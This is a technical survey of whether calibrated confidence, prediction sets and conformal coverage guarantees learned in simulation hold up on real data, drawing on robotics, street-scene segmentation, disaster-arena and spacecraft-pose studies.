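# Whether calibrated uncertainty survives the transfer from simulation to reality

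## What is calibrated uncertainty, and what separates simulation from reality?

A learned system has calibrated uncertainty when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a robot reports 80% confidence on each of a hundred attempts, about eighty should succeed. Robots and automated vehicles use these numbers to decide whether to carry on, slow down or call a person. Developers often train and calibrate these machines in a simulator, then run them in the physical world, where light, friction and people differ from their simulated versions.

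A robot can use a confidence estimate to decide when to hand control to an expert. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adds such an estimate to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Over 300 runs of ten simulated tabletop tasks, a robot arm succeeded 88.7% of the time without assistance. Success rose to 94.7% when low confidence triggered a short handover to an expert controller in 10% of the runs, compared with 89.7% when handovers occurred in a random 9%. However, the researchers picked the low-confidence runs by ranking complete recordings, which a live robot could not do. More handovers did not always help either, as success was 92.0% when they occurred in 30% of runs.

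All of this depends on the confidence falling when something goes wrong. Godwin (2026) points out in *CalVLA* that a robot can keep issuing confident actions after its gripper has missed the object. Godwin took the action probabilities of OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, on 100 simulated test runs and measured how often a failed run had a lower score than a successful one. The result was 45%, where chance would give 50%. A handover rule based on this score would send the expert to the wrong runs, and many of the missed grasps would be silent failures, errors that nothing in the system's output reveals. Further training on the outcomes of past runs raised the figure to 74%, though task success fell from 58% to 55%. A silent failure in a simulator only requires a reset, but the consequences can be much worse near a person or on a road.

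### Measuring calibration

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) defines calibration for a robot as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every c between 0 and 1, where C is the confidence the robot reports and Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it does not. Researchers can't check this exactly, because a finite set of trials contains few with any one value of c. Instead, they group predictions of similar confidence into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

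Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the number of predictions and n_b the number that fall in bin b, so fuller bins count for more.

Suppose a pedestrian detector makes 100 predictions in simulation, each at confidence 0.9, and 90 of them are right. All the predictions fall in one bin, so ECE is |0.90 − 0.90| = 0. On a real car, the detector makes another 100 predictions at 0.9, but only 70 are right, so ECE rises to |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. A planner that allows for one error in ten now has to handle three errors in ten. Because the reported confidence is the same in both cases, only someone with the correct labels for the real images can detect the change.

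An ECE of 0.20 does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *AUGCAL* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which studies models trained with synthetic images, also reports overconfidence on errors, the mean confidence a model gives to its wrong predictions. In the example, this is 0.9 in both simulation and reality, although the errors have tripled, so neither measure can replace the other. The usual repair for a miscalibrated classifier is temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by one number that developers fit after training. Fitting that number on the simulated predictions above would change nothing, because they are already calibrated.

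A predictor can also have a low ECE without distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. Huang and colleagues tried a predictor that gave every run the same confidence, the average success rate, and it reached an ECE of 0.017. Their own method had a worse ECE, 0.062, but it ranked a failed run below a successful one 88% of the time, while the constant guess could not rank them at all. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that ECE also depends on the choice of bins and becomes unreliable on small test sets. This is a problem for tests on physical robots. Huang and colleagues measured an average ECE of 0.10 on 151 real runs, about 50 for each of three tasks. Dividing one task's runs into ten equal bins would put about five in each, so one more failure would change a bin's accuracy by about 20 percentage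 points.

The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between each confidence and its outcome. For the pedestrian detector, it rises from 0.09 in simulation to 0.25 in reality. The score combines calibration and how well the confidences separate one outcome from the other in one number, so many studies report it alongside ECE.

### Prediction sets and alarms

Some systems express uncertainty with a prediction set, a list of possible answers instead of just one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. A language model proposes several next steps and scores each, and the set keeps every step whose score clears a threshold. If one step remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

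The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled calibration data to turn a model's output into a set that contains the truth with a chosen probability, 1 − α (90% when α = 0.1). Coverage is the fraction of cases in which the set contains the truth. A set that lists every option always contains it, so a useful set must also be short. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and test cases would not change their joint distribution. Simulated and real kitchens may well not satisfy this. If they don't, the set can omit the plastic bowl and contain only the metal one, and the robot will then act without asking.

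An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector raises an alarm when input or behavior differs from what the system encountered in training. It scores how unfamiliar the input or behavior is and compares the score with a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of abnormal cases that trigger the alarm, and its false positive rate is the share of normal cases that do. A more sensitive threshold raises both. An alarm does not show whether the network's output is wrong, because a network may handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and fail on a familiar one. If developers set the threshold using simulated images, the detector may flag every real image as unfamiliar.

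### Noise in the world and gaps in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world itself, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. For example, nobody can tell from a single camera frame whether a person at the curb will step into the road, and collecting more such frames would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, as when a network trained on dry roads receives an image of snow, and more data can reduce it. Moving from simulation to reality can increase both, since real sensors are noisier and real scenes are less familiar to the model. An ordinary classifier's confidence does not distinguish between the two, and it can be high even on an input unlike anything in the training data.

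Two widely used methods estimate a model's uncertainty due to limited training data by measuring the spread of several predictions for the same input. Dropout sampling runs the input through one network many times, switching off a different random part of the network each time. An ensemble uses several networks trained separately, usually from different random starting points. With either method, the predictions tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and can differ elsewhere.

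Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, combined the two methods in a drone and a model car that slow down when they are unsure. Their cautious estimate of the collision probability is

P = L(mean + λ · standard deviation)

where the mean and standard deviation describe the sampled network outputs, L is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets the degree of caution. Take a mean of −3. With no spread, the collision probability is about 5%. With a standard deviation of 2 and λ = 1 it becomes L(−1), about 27%. The controller multiplies this probability by a cost that grows with the square of the speed, so in an unfamiliar corridor the cheapest plan is a slow one.

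However, networks that learned from the same simulator can share its mistakes and agree on a wrong answer. The drone then flies fast because their disagreement is low.

### The parts of the simulation-to-reality gap

The simulation-to-reality gap is the set of differences between simulated and real observations or behavior. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) caution against treating it as a single thing in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. Appearance is the most visible part. Fast renderers assume an ideal pinhole camera and leave out lens flare, color fringing and rolling-shutter distortion. Sensor noise is a separate problem. Many simulators add random noise of one fixed strength, whereas a real depth camera's error varies with distance and surface, and its depth images have holes at the edges of objects.

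Dynamics covers how things move and touch. Most simulators treat bodies as rigid and simplify contact, but real robot links bend, gears have play, soft materials deform, and motors lose torque as the battery voltage sags. Latency comes from motor electronics, which add delays of hundreds of microseconds, and from communication links that lag or lose data. The world keeps changing while the computer works, so a target position can be out of date before the arm moves, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI*. Simulated people mostly follow predefined motions with a few basic reactions, and a policy can come to rely on those patterns.

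The mix of scenarios can be wrong even in an otherwise perfect simulator, which makes it easy to overlook. Suppose a detector always reports 0.9 confidence and is right on 95% of images in clear weather and 65% in rain. If one simulated image in six shows rain, overall accuracy is 90% and ECE is 0. In a town where half the images show rain, accuracy is 80% and ECE is 0.10, even though the simulator reproduced both kinds of weather exactly. Test designers often distort the mix on purpose, because a major reason to simulate is to stage rare hazards.

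An experiment can combine simulated and real components. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and classifies six components of each set-up separately: the scenario, the actors, perception, localization, actuation, and the control computer with its software. For example, a physical car with real steering can drive among virtual traffic and pedestrians.

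Small differences grow once a system acts on its own output. *Physical AI* (2026), a book that shares its title with the survey by Gao and colleagues, gives a known bound for robots that learn by imitating an expert. If the robot errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits, its excess cost over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the excess cost. This happens because an early error can put the robot in a situation its demonstrations didn't cover, where its next action is worse.

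Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap separately from the reality gap, as |J_sim − J_real|, the absolute difference between a policy's average scores in simulation and in reality. A robust policy can keep the performance gap small even when the reality gap is large. But the performance gap does not measure calibration. A robot may succeed on 90% of runs in both settings and still, in reality, fail on the runs where its confidence is highest.

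### Changed inputs and changed answers

How to correct for a gap between simulation and reality depends on which probabilities differ between them. Let x be the input and y the right answer. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while the relation P(y | x) stays the same. Chattopadhyay and colleagues make this assumption for street scenes, where a rendered sidewalk and a photographed one look different but "sidewalk" is the correct label for both. The assumption allows them to write the calibration loss on real images as an average over simulated images, each weighted by w(x) = P_real(x)/P_sim(x), so labels from the simulator could in principle be enough. However, the simulator must produce, at least occasionally, everything that occurs in reality, because reweighting can't account for scenes that never appear in the simulation.

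Other differences change P(y | x) itself. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though a real fixture would not hold it there. Similarly, if the simulator gets friction wrong, a simulated cup can stay in the gripper while the real cup slides out, even with the same camera image and grasp. Reweighting the simulated cases does not help, because their labels are wrong for the real task. Confidence about what an image contains is vulnerable mainly to covariate shift, but confidence that an action will work is vulnerable to both kinds of change. Only real outcomes can reveal that the simulator gave a familiar input the wrong label.

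Most of the early evidence concerns changed inputs. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared the main methods of the time on image, text and advertising data, and found that with every method, uncertainty estimates got worse as the inputs shifted further from the training data. Good calibration on unshifted test data usually did not carry over to shifted data.

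Newer models are better calibrated under shift, though not in every case. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, such as a change of medical scanner. Classifiers that started from foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Ensembles were still among the most effective ways to improve calibration, and improvements under shift often made calibration worse on unshifted data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) likewise reports that calibration is fairly stable under shift for current image models, whereas older ones became markedly overconfident. But the satellite-image models in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had an ECE of 0.400 under cloud, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not reduce it (0.403). These studies cover shifts among photographs,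 medical scans and satellite images, so they apply to the transfer from simulation to reality only by analogy.

### Run-time uncertainty and test results

The accuracy of a machine's uncertainty is different from the validity of its test results, though the two are easily confused. Run-time uncertainty is accurate if the confidence, prediction set or alarm is right for the real input that the machine is processing. A simulation test result is valid if the failure rate, or the pass/fail verdict, would be the same in the physical world. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways such a verdict can be wrong. If conditions in the simulator are easier than in reality, some real failures never occur in it, which gives engineers false confidence. A simulator can also give false alarms by producing failures that do not recur in reality, so engineers spend time on defects of the simulator.

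A robot's uncertainty can be well calibrated even when simulation mispredicts its performance, and the reverse is also possible. Imagine a delivery robot whose confidence correctly drops on icy sidewalks. It stops and calls for help far more often than it did in simulation, so the simulated completion rate is wrong even though the robot's uncertainty is sound. Another robot may complete exactly as many deliveries as the simulator predicted but give no warning before the ones it fails.

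## Do confidence scores learned from synthetic images stay calibrated on real ones?

Confidence scores learned from synthetic images are usually less well calibrated on real ones, and a correction fitted on more synthetic images often fails to fix them. In an early test, *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021) compared two car detectors on Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs. The detector trained on Sim10K, a set of 10,000 synthetic street images, had a much worse expected calibration error (ECE) than the one trained on Cityscapes. The two sets also differ in street layout and which objects appear together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rendering.

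Developers train on synthetic images because a simulator labels them automatically, whereas marking every pixel of one Cityscapes photograph can take an hour and a half. A common compromise is unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains a network on labelled synthetic images together with unlabelled real ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report scores for networks that assign a class to every pixel of a Cityscapes photograph. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes and expressed as a percentage. A network trained on real photographs scores about 81, one trained only on images from the game Grand Theft Auto V scores 53, and the best adapted network in their tests scored 76.

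Nearly all of this evidence comes from cameras. Researchers have studied confidence for LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, but with real scans. *Uncertainty-Aware Scene Understanding via Efficient Sampling-Free Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports calibration errors of 1.70% and 1.33% for two networks on SemanticKITTI, a set of real street scans. *Invascal* (2026) adds real scans from a city and from rainy country roads. Good calibration is therefore possible with LiDAR, but neither study tests whether a network trained on simulated scans stays calibrated on real ones.

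### Confidence in mistakes

Adaptation improves accuracy, but it can also make networks overconfident. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) compared adaptation methods on 12 transfers between artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs. The more accurate methods had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), and adapted networks were worse calibrated than a network trained on the labelled images alone.

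One likely cause is that nothing in the training penalizes a confident mistake on a real image. Entropy minimization (EntMin), for example, rewards a network for making confident predictions on unlabelled photographs. If the network gives a pixel 60% for sidewalk and 40% for road, moving to 100% for sidewalk lowers the training loss by the same amount whether the pixel shows a sidewalk or a road. HRDA, a stronger method, uses self-training, which treats the most likely answer from a slowly updated copy of the network as the label. If that answer is wrong, further training reinforces it.

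In 2023, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that better-adapted networks were more confident in their mistakes. With one network design, replacing EntMin with HRDA raised the segmentation score from 47.8 to 64.1, but mean confidence on errors also rose, from 75.8% to 86.5%. In their example images, the network labels sidewalk as road with very high confidence. Yet expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 4.93% to 3.52%, the opposite of the pattern Wang and colleagues saw in 2020.

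Part of the rise in confidence on errors is expected when accuracy improves, even if calibration is perfect. If one network gives every pixel a confidence of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time, and another gives every pixel 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but their mean confidence on errors is 0.80 and 0.95 respectively. So the 2023 result does not show that adaptation damages calibration overall, but it does mean that a fixed confidence threshold may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even if there are fewer of them.

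Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, found a similar result outside street scenes, using a network trained on synthetic images to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation. On real images of a satellite mockup, the network's wrong estimates were as confident as its correct ones.

### A bound on calibration error in real images

Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed a training method, AugCal, around a bound on how badly calibrated a network can be on real images. Let L be a calibration loss that is never negative, and let w be the weight P_real(x)/P_sim(x) from the earlier discussion of covariate shift. If that assumption holds, then

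E_real[L] = E_sim[w · L] ≤ ½ E_sim[w²] + ½ E_sim[L²]

The inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. Developers can make the second term small by training for calibration on labelled synthetic images. The first term measures the divergence between the two sets of images (technically, the exponential of a Rényi divergence), so it doesn't depend on the network's confidence. It grows when scenes that are common in reality are rare in the simulator. To lower it, developers need to make the synthetic images more like real ones.

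The bound is too loose to predict the actual error. The detector in the earlier rain example always reports 0.9 confidence. One simulated image in six shows rain, compared with half of the real images. Rainy images therefore have a weight of 3 and clear ones a weight of 0.6, so E_sim[w²] is 9/6 + 5 × 0.36/6 = 1.8. This makes the bound's first term 0.9, although the detector's ECE on real images is 0.10. The first term can't fall below 0.5 even if simulated and real images have identical distributions, because the weights average 1 and their squares must average at least 1. The formula helps explain why a method might work, but nobody could use it to certify a perception system.

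### What AugCal changed

AugCal makes two changes to an existing adaptation method. It first alters the synthetic images, usually with PASTA, which randomly strengthens or weakens an image's spatial frequencies. Fine detail changes most, while the layout stays recognizable. For the game images, this brought the network's internal features about 10% closer to those of real photographs. AugCal then adds a training penalty equal to the absolute difference between mean accuracy and mean confidence on the altered images.

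This penalty is weaker than the loss in the bound because it compares only averages. In simulation, the rain detector's mean confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so it would receive no penalty, even though its confidence is too low in clear weather and much too high in rain.

AugCal lowered ECE on Cityscapes from 5.34% to 3.43% when used with EntMin and a more recent network design. It also raised the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from errors, from 45.93 to 62.66. To compute PRR, researchers discard predictions in order of increasing confidence and track the accuracy of the rest. A random order scores 0, and an order that discards every error first scores 100. Altering the images alone raised PRR to only 48.05, and the penalty alone raised it to 52.52.

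However, the mean confidence on errors hardly moved, from 82.83% to 82.80%. ECE and PRR can still improve if confidence rises on correct predictions. The street scenes that Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate are consistent with this, since the share of pixels that were both correct and above 95% confidence rose from 69.4% to 72.7%. The network's segmentation score also rose from 65.7 to 70.3, and this gain in accuracy may account for part of the improvement in ECE. AugCal would help a robot that ranks its predictions and sends the least confident to a person, but a robot that accepts every prediction above 80% confidence would still accept many of the mistakes.

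Chattopadhyay and colleagues also computed calibration error on wrong predictions alone, which did fall, from 77.7% to 73.0%. In principle, this error should equal the mean confidence on wrong predictions, because their accuracy is zero in every bin. The two figures differ, presumably because of how they were averaged over pixels and images, so the size of the remaining overconfidence is less certain than it would appear from either figure alone.

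The benefit was smaller for HRDA, where ECE fell from 2.86% to 2.45% and PRR rose from 68.9 to 70.4. Another test of AugCal used VisDA, a benchmark with about 152,000 synthetic and 55,000 real images of 12 kinds of object. There, confidence on errors did fall, from 89.1% to 85.7%, and ECE fell from 7.67% to 6.84%. Giving the penalty more weight can reduce confidence in mistakes much further, but it can also make segmentation much worse. With a weight 100 times the usual one, the calibration error on wrong predictions fell to 52.2%, but the EntMin network's segmentation score fell to 27.7.

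### The same arena, rendered and photographed

*Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) tests two networks from a search-and-rescue robot on renderings of a disaster arena from the simulator Isaac Sim and on photographs of a physical copy of the arena. This transfer is easier than the one from a video game to real streets because the scenes have nearly the same content. The test is also small, with one arena, 52 rendered test images and 72 photographs.

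The first network sorts small square image patches into ground, grass, gravel and wood. On renderings, its accuracy was 60.4% and its ECE was 0.385; on photographs, they were 58.1% and 0.403. The network was overconfident at every confidence level, so its mean confidence must be roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 99% on renderings and 98% on photographs. The test on renderings was enough to reveal this overconfidence.

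It is not clear whether the move to photographs made calibration worse. Argüello Ron and colleagues first treated all patches as independent and calculated a 95% interval of +0.005 to +0.032 for the change in ECE. But patches from one photograph share the same light and surfaces, so the 11,413 real patches carry much less information than the same number of independent patches would. When they resampled whole images instead, the interval widened to −0.022 to +0.059, which includes zero. The fall in accuracy is just as uncertain. Calibration error increased most for ground patches, from 0.253 to 0.324, and decreased slightly for wood patches.

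The second network, a version of the widely used YOLO detector, outlines and names regions of an image. Its ECE appeared to improve from 0.448 on renderings to 0.035 on photographs, and its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 98.5%. But these figures cover only the pixels that the network labelled. Emission coverage, the fraction of the input on which a model gives any prediction, fell from 6.0% of pixels to 1.0%. The network had stopped labelling most of the regions that were difficult for it, and the few labels that remained were confident and almost always correct.

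The network was set to label anything above 0.1% confidence, so a strict threshold does not explain this drop. The test also scored only pixels whose true surface was grass, gravel or wood. The ECE of 0.035 therefore covers about 218,000 of the 66 million pixels in the photographs, or 0.3%. An engineer who saw only the accuracy and the ECE would probably approve this detector. If the robot's planner then treated unlabelled areas as free of hazards, every omission would be a failure that gave no warning.

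*A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) found the same pattern without a simulator when it tested another YOLO model on increasingly distorted photographs. The usual calibration error for detectors rose slightly under mild distortion, then fell as the distortion got worse. Three alternative measures, designed to assess calibration over the whole detection task, got worse as expected. The drop from 6.0% to 1.0% comes from one small arena, but the results on distorted photographs also support the warning that a detector's ECE can improve while the detector gets worse.

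### Corrections fitted on synthetic images

Temperature scaling is attractive for simulation work because it needs only one fitted number and never changes which answer the network ranks highest. However, that number is hard to choose without real labels. The table shows ECE on real images in five tests, before and after temperature scaling fitted on synthetic images. Wang and colleagues also fitted the temperature with the real labels, which would not normally be available.

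| Network and test | Source | No correction | Fitted on synthetic images | Fitted on real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted with MDD, VisDA | Wang and colleagues | 30.5% | 29.1% | 7.4% |
| Adapted with MCD, VisDA | Wang and colleagues | 25.7% | 23.2% | 1.8% |
| Adapted with SDAT, VisDA | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 8.1% | 8.2% | not tested |
| Terrain classifier, disaster arena | Argüello Ron and colleagues | 40.3% | 6.7% | not tested |
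| YOLO, disaster arena | Argüello Ron and colleagues | 3.5% | 64.2% | not tested |

Fitting a temperature on synthetic images improved calibration little, if at all, for all three VisDA networks. Fitting it with real labels reduced ECE by more than three quarters for MDD and by more than nine tenths for MCD. A single temperature can therefore correct most of the error, but fitting it on synthetic images gives the wrong value.

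Temperature scaling changed the SDAT network's ECE too little to distinguish from noise, but it clearly did harm by making the network more confident in its errors. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues fitted the temperature on a held-out fifth of the synthetic images, mean confidence on misclassified real images rose from 89.5% to 94.0%. Only a temperature below 1 raises confidence, so the network must have been underconfident on the synthetic images, and correcting this raised its confidence on all images, real ones included. Fitting the temperature on altered synthetic images didn't help, and adding temperature scaling to a network already trained with AugCal raised ECE from 7.2% to 8.0%.

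The best and worst results in the table both came from the disaster arena. The terrain classifier was overconfident by about 39 percentage points in simulation and about 40 on photographs, so one correction suited both. That correction divided the raw scores by a fitted temperature of 12. If a network's raw score for wood is 6 higher than its score for gravel, and those are the only two options, its confidence in wood is 99.8%. Dividing the scores by 12 lowers this to 62%, which is much closer to how often the classifier was right.

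The temperature fitted for YOLO was 19, which lowered the confidence of a network that was often wrong on renderings. On photographs, 98.5% of the few predictions that remained were right, but the correction reduced their mean confidence to about 34% and increased ECE 18-fold. A correction fitted in simulation works if the network is miscalibrated in the same direction and by a similar amount in reality, and developers need some labelled real images to check this.

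Argüello Ron and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which maps raw confidence to observed accuracy with a step function that never decreases. Fitted on renderings, it cut the terrain classifier's ECE on photographs by 82%, from 0.403 to 0.071. Temperature scaling did just as well (0.067), but isotonic regression also raised accuracy from 58.1% to 66.7%, because it adjusts each class separately and can change which class scores highest. For YOLO, it raised ECE to 0.248, a smaller increase than with temperature scaling but still seven times the uncorrected value. The evidence that calibration fails to transfer is much broader than the terrain classifier's good result, which comes from one unusual network in one arena. The VisDA results agree with the earlier findings on satellite images under cloud.

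Some methods use unlabelled real images to find a better temperature. TransCal (Wang and colleagues) trains a small classifier to distinguish the features of synthetic images from those of real ones. If the classifier gives a synthetic image a 90% probability of being real, that image gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. TransCal then chooses the temperature that minimizes the weighted ECE on labelled synthetic images. At a probability of 99%, the weight would be 99, and a few such images could dominate the result. To prevent this, TransCal raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1, which it learns along with the temperature. With a power of ½, for example, the weights 9 and 99 become 3 and about 10.

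On VisDA, TransCal reduced ECE from 30.5% to 16.1% for MDD and from 25.7% to 7.8% for MCD. These errors are far lower than with ordinary temperature scaling, but still two to four times those achieved with real labels. The results also varied considerably between runs. On MDD, close variants of the method had similar averages, with a spread of three to six percentage points between runs.

Such weights can be hard to estimate. Argüello Ron and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish photographs of the disaster arena from renderings using only the average and spread of each image's red, green and blue values. Although both sets showed the same arena, the classifier ranked a photograph above a rendering 99.9% of the time. When the two sets are so easy to separate, the weights depend on very few images, or on how the classifier extrapolates.

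Other researchers have tried to avoid using the weights. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in work later published as *Pseudo-Calibration* (2024), calibrate on the unlabelled real images themselves. *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models* (2022) proposes selective scaling, which uses a second classifier to predict which of the network's answers are wrong so that their confidence scores can be corrected differently. It achieved a lower ECE than six other corrections across seven shifts between datasets, but the transfer from SYNTHIA, a set of synthetic street scenes, to Cityscapes was still among the worst calibrated of the seven.

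### Prediction sets for the terrain classifier

Conformal prediction produces prediction sets that can reach their target coverage without calibrated confidence. Argüello Ron and colleagues tried it on the terrain classifier, using renderings as calibration data. The standard method's sets contained the correct output in 100% of cases, but only because every set contained all five possible outputs.

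The classifier's extreme confidence caused this, and the same thing happened on renderings. To score a calibration example, the method adds up the class probabilities, starting with the most likely class and stopping at the true one. If the classifier gives its first choice a probability of almost 1, the sum is about 1 whether that choice is right or wrong. It did so for 87% of the 16,673 calibration patches. The threshold was therefore 1, which no class's score exceeds. Weighting the calibration images by their similarity to the photographs didn't change the outcome.

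Softening the probabilities with a temperature before building the sets helped somewhat. At a target of 90%, coverage was 86.2% on renderings and 93.0% on photographs, and the sets averaged four outputs. The results were better at 80%, with coverage of about 79% on both and an average of 2.5 outputs. At 95%, every set again contained all five outputs.

Only adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each observed error, came close to all three targets on photographs, with coverage of 95.7%, 90.7% and 80.6%. Its prediction sets contained an average of 4.2, 3.5 and 2.5 classes. One of the five possible classes is background, which never occurs in the test data, so a set of 4.2 classes excludes very little. The method also received the true label of each photographed patch as it ran, which a robot in a collapsed building would not have.

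## Does a coverage guarantee obtained in simulation hold on real data?

A coverage guarantee obtained in simulation may not hold on real data. In one test with photographs of a model satellite, prediction sets that should have contained the truth 70% of the time did so for only 1.5% of the images. The guarantee is a theorem, so it can fail only if one of its assumptions does. The assumption in doubt here is that the simulated calibration cases and the real ones are exchangeable.

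### Split conformal prediction step by step

The usual version of the method, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained model and n labelled cases that played no part in its training. The developer also chooses a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when the label y fits the model's output for the input x badly. For a classifier, it could be 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y. The procedure has three steps:

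1. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n calibration cases.
2. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold τ, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new input, put every label with a score of at most τ into the prediction set.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3.

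If the cases are exchangeable, the score of the new case's true label is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 positions when sorted with the 99 calibration scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is at most τ and the set contains the true label. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α, and if no two scores are equal it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

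The argument doesn't require an accurate model, because a poor model just gets larger sets. The argument uses exchangeability only once, to establish that the new score is equally likely to occupy any position in the order. If a network makes larger errors on photographs than on renderings, a real case's score tends to rank near the top, above the threshold. Adding more renderings doesn't help, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold.

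### How much coverage a shift can cost

When the calibration and real scores have different distributions, part of the guarantee can survive. The total variation distance, d_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. One such event is that a score is at most τ. A score from the calibration distribution is at most τ with probability at least 1 − α, and for a real score this probability can be lower by at most d_TV. Therefore

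coverage ≥ 1 − α − d_TV

Barber and colleagues published a general form of this bound in 2023. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, point out that the distance in the bound is between scores, not images. A rendering can look artificial and still be a good calibration case if the network errs on it about as much as on a photograph. So the fact that rendered and real images in the disaster arena can be separated almost perfectly does not by itself mean that coverage is lost.

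The bound has limited use before deployment, because computing a real score requires the true label. With labelled real data, researchers can apply the bound in reverse, using the observed coverage to work out how far apart the simulated and real scores must be.

### A test on spacecraft images

A spacecraft that approaches another to repair or remove it has to estimate the other's position and orientation, known as its pose. Accurate pose labels are difficult and costly to obtain in orbit, so developers train and calibrate pose estimators on renderings. Chenni and colleagues measured the effect of this practice using SPEED+, a dataset that contains 59,960 renderings of a satellite as well as photographs of a physical mock-up. The 6,740 Lightbox photographs were taken under diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from Earth. The 2,791 Sunlamp photographs were taken under direct light, which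 causes glare and lens flare.

The network, trained only on renderings, locates 11 landmarks on the satellite. For landmark k it gives a most likely position q_k and a probability p_k. If y_k is the true position, the score of an image is

s = max over k of p_k · ‖y_k − q_k‖

so it depends on the worst landmark, and it is largest when the network is confident and wrong. The threshold τ turns into a disk around each predicted landmark with radius τ/p_k. If τ is 4 pixels, a landmark with a probability of 0.8 gets a radius of 5 pixels and one with a probability of 0.2 gets a radius of 20. The prediction set consists of all poses that place every landmark inside its disk.

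This score will be larger on real photographs than on synthetic images if the network's errors grow and its confidence does not fall to match. Dolgov found that wrong pose estimates on mock-up images had confidence as high as correct ones, which suggests that this is a realistic concern.

The table shows the results from Chenni and colleagues, who calibrated on renderings and tested on photographs. An empty set means no pose fits all 11 disks, and a silent failure is a set that contains some poses but not the true one.

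| Photographs | Target coverage | Actual coverage | Empty sets | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | 90% | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Lightbox | 80% | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| Lightbox | 70% | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| Sunlamp | 90% | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Sunlamp | 80% | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| Sunlamp | 70% | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

At a 95% target, however, coverage was 96.6% on Lightbox and 96.8% on Sunlamp, so the guarantee appeared to hold. On Lightbox, this happened because most of the real scores lie between the 70th and 90th percentiles of the synthetic scores, below the cutoff for a 95% target. Only 10.4% of the real scores fall below the 70th percentile, while 80.4% fall below the 90th. A developer who tested only the 95% target would have missed this shift.

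The bound gives a minimum size for this shift. Coverage of 10.4% at a 70% target requires 0.104 ≥ 0.70 − d_TV, so the distance between the synthetic and Lightbox scores is at least 0.596. For Sunlamp, the 80% target gives the largest minimum distance, 0.694. With a distance of 0.596, the bound guarantees only about 35% coverage at a 95% target, far below the 96.6% that Chenni and colleagues observed. The high coverage at 95% therefore depended on where these particular scores lay.

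### Silent failures and empty sets

If the set is empty, no pose fits and the spacecraft can back away. A silent failure gives no such warning and could lead to an unsafe maneuver. Calibrating on renderings led to silent failures on up to 43.5% of the photographs.

The Sunlamp figure of 26.0% at a 70% target looks better only because most of the sets there were empty. About 94% of the non-empty sets excluded the true pose, compared with 81% on Lightbox.

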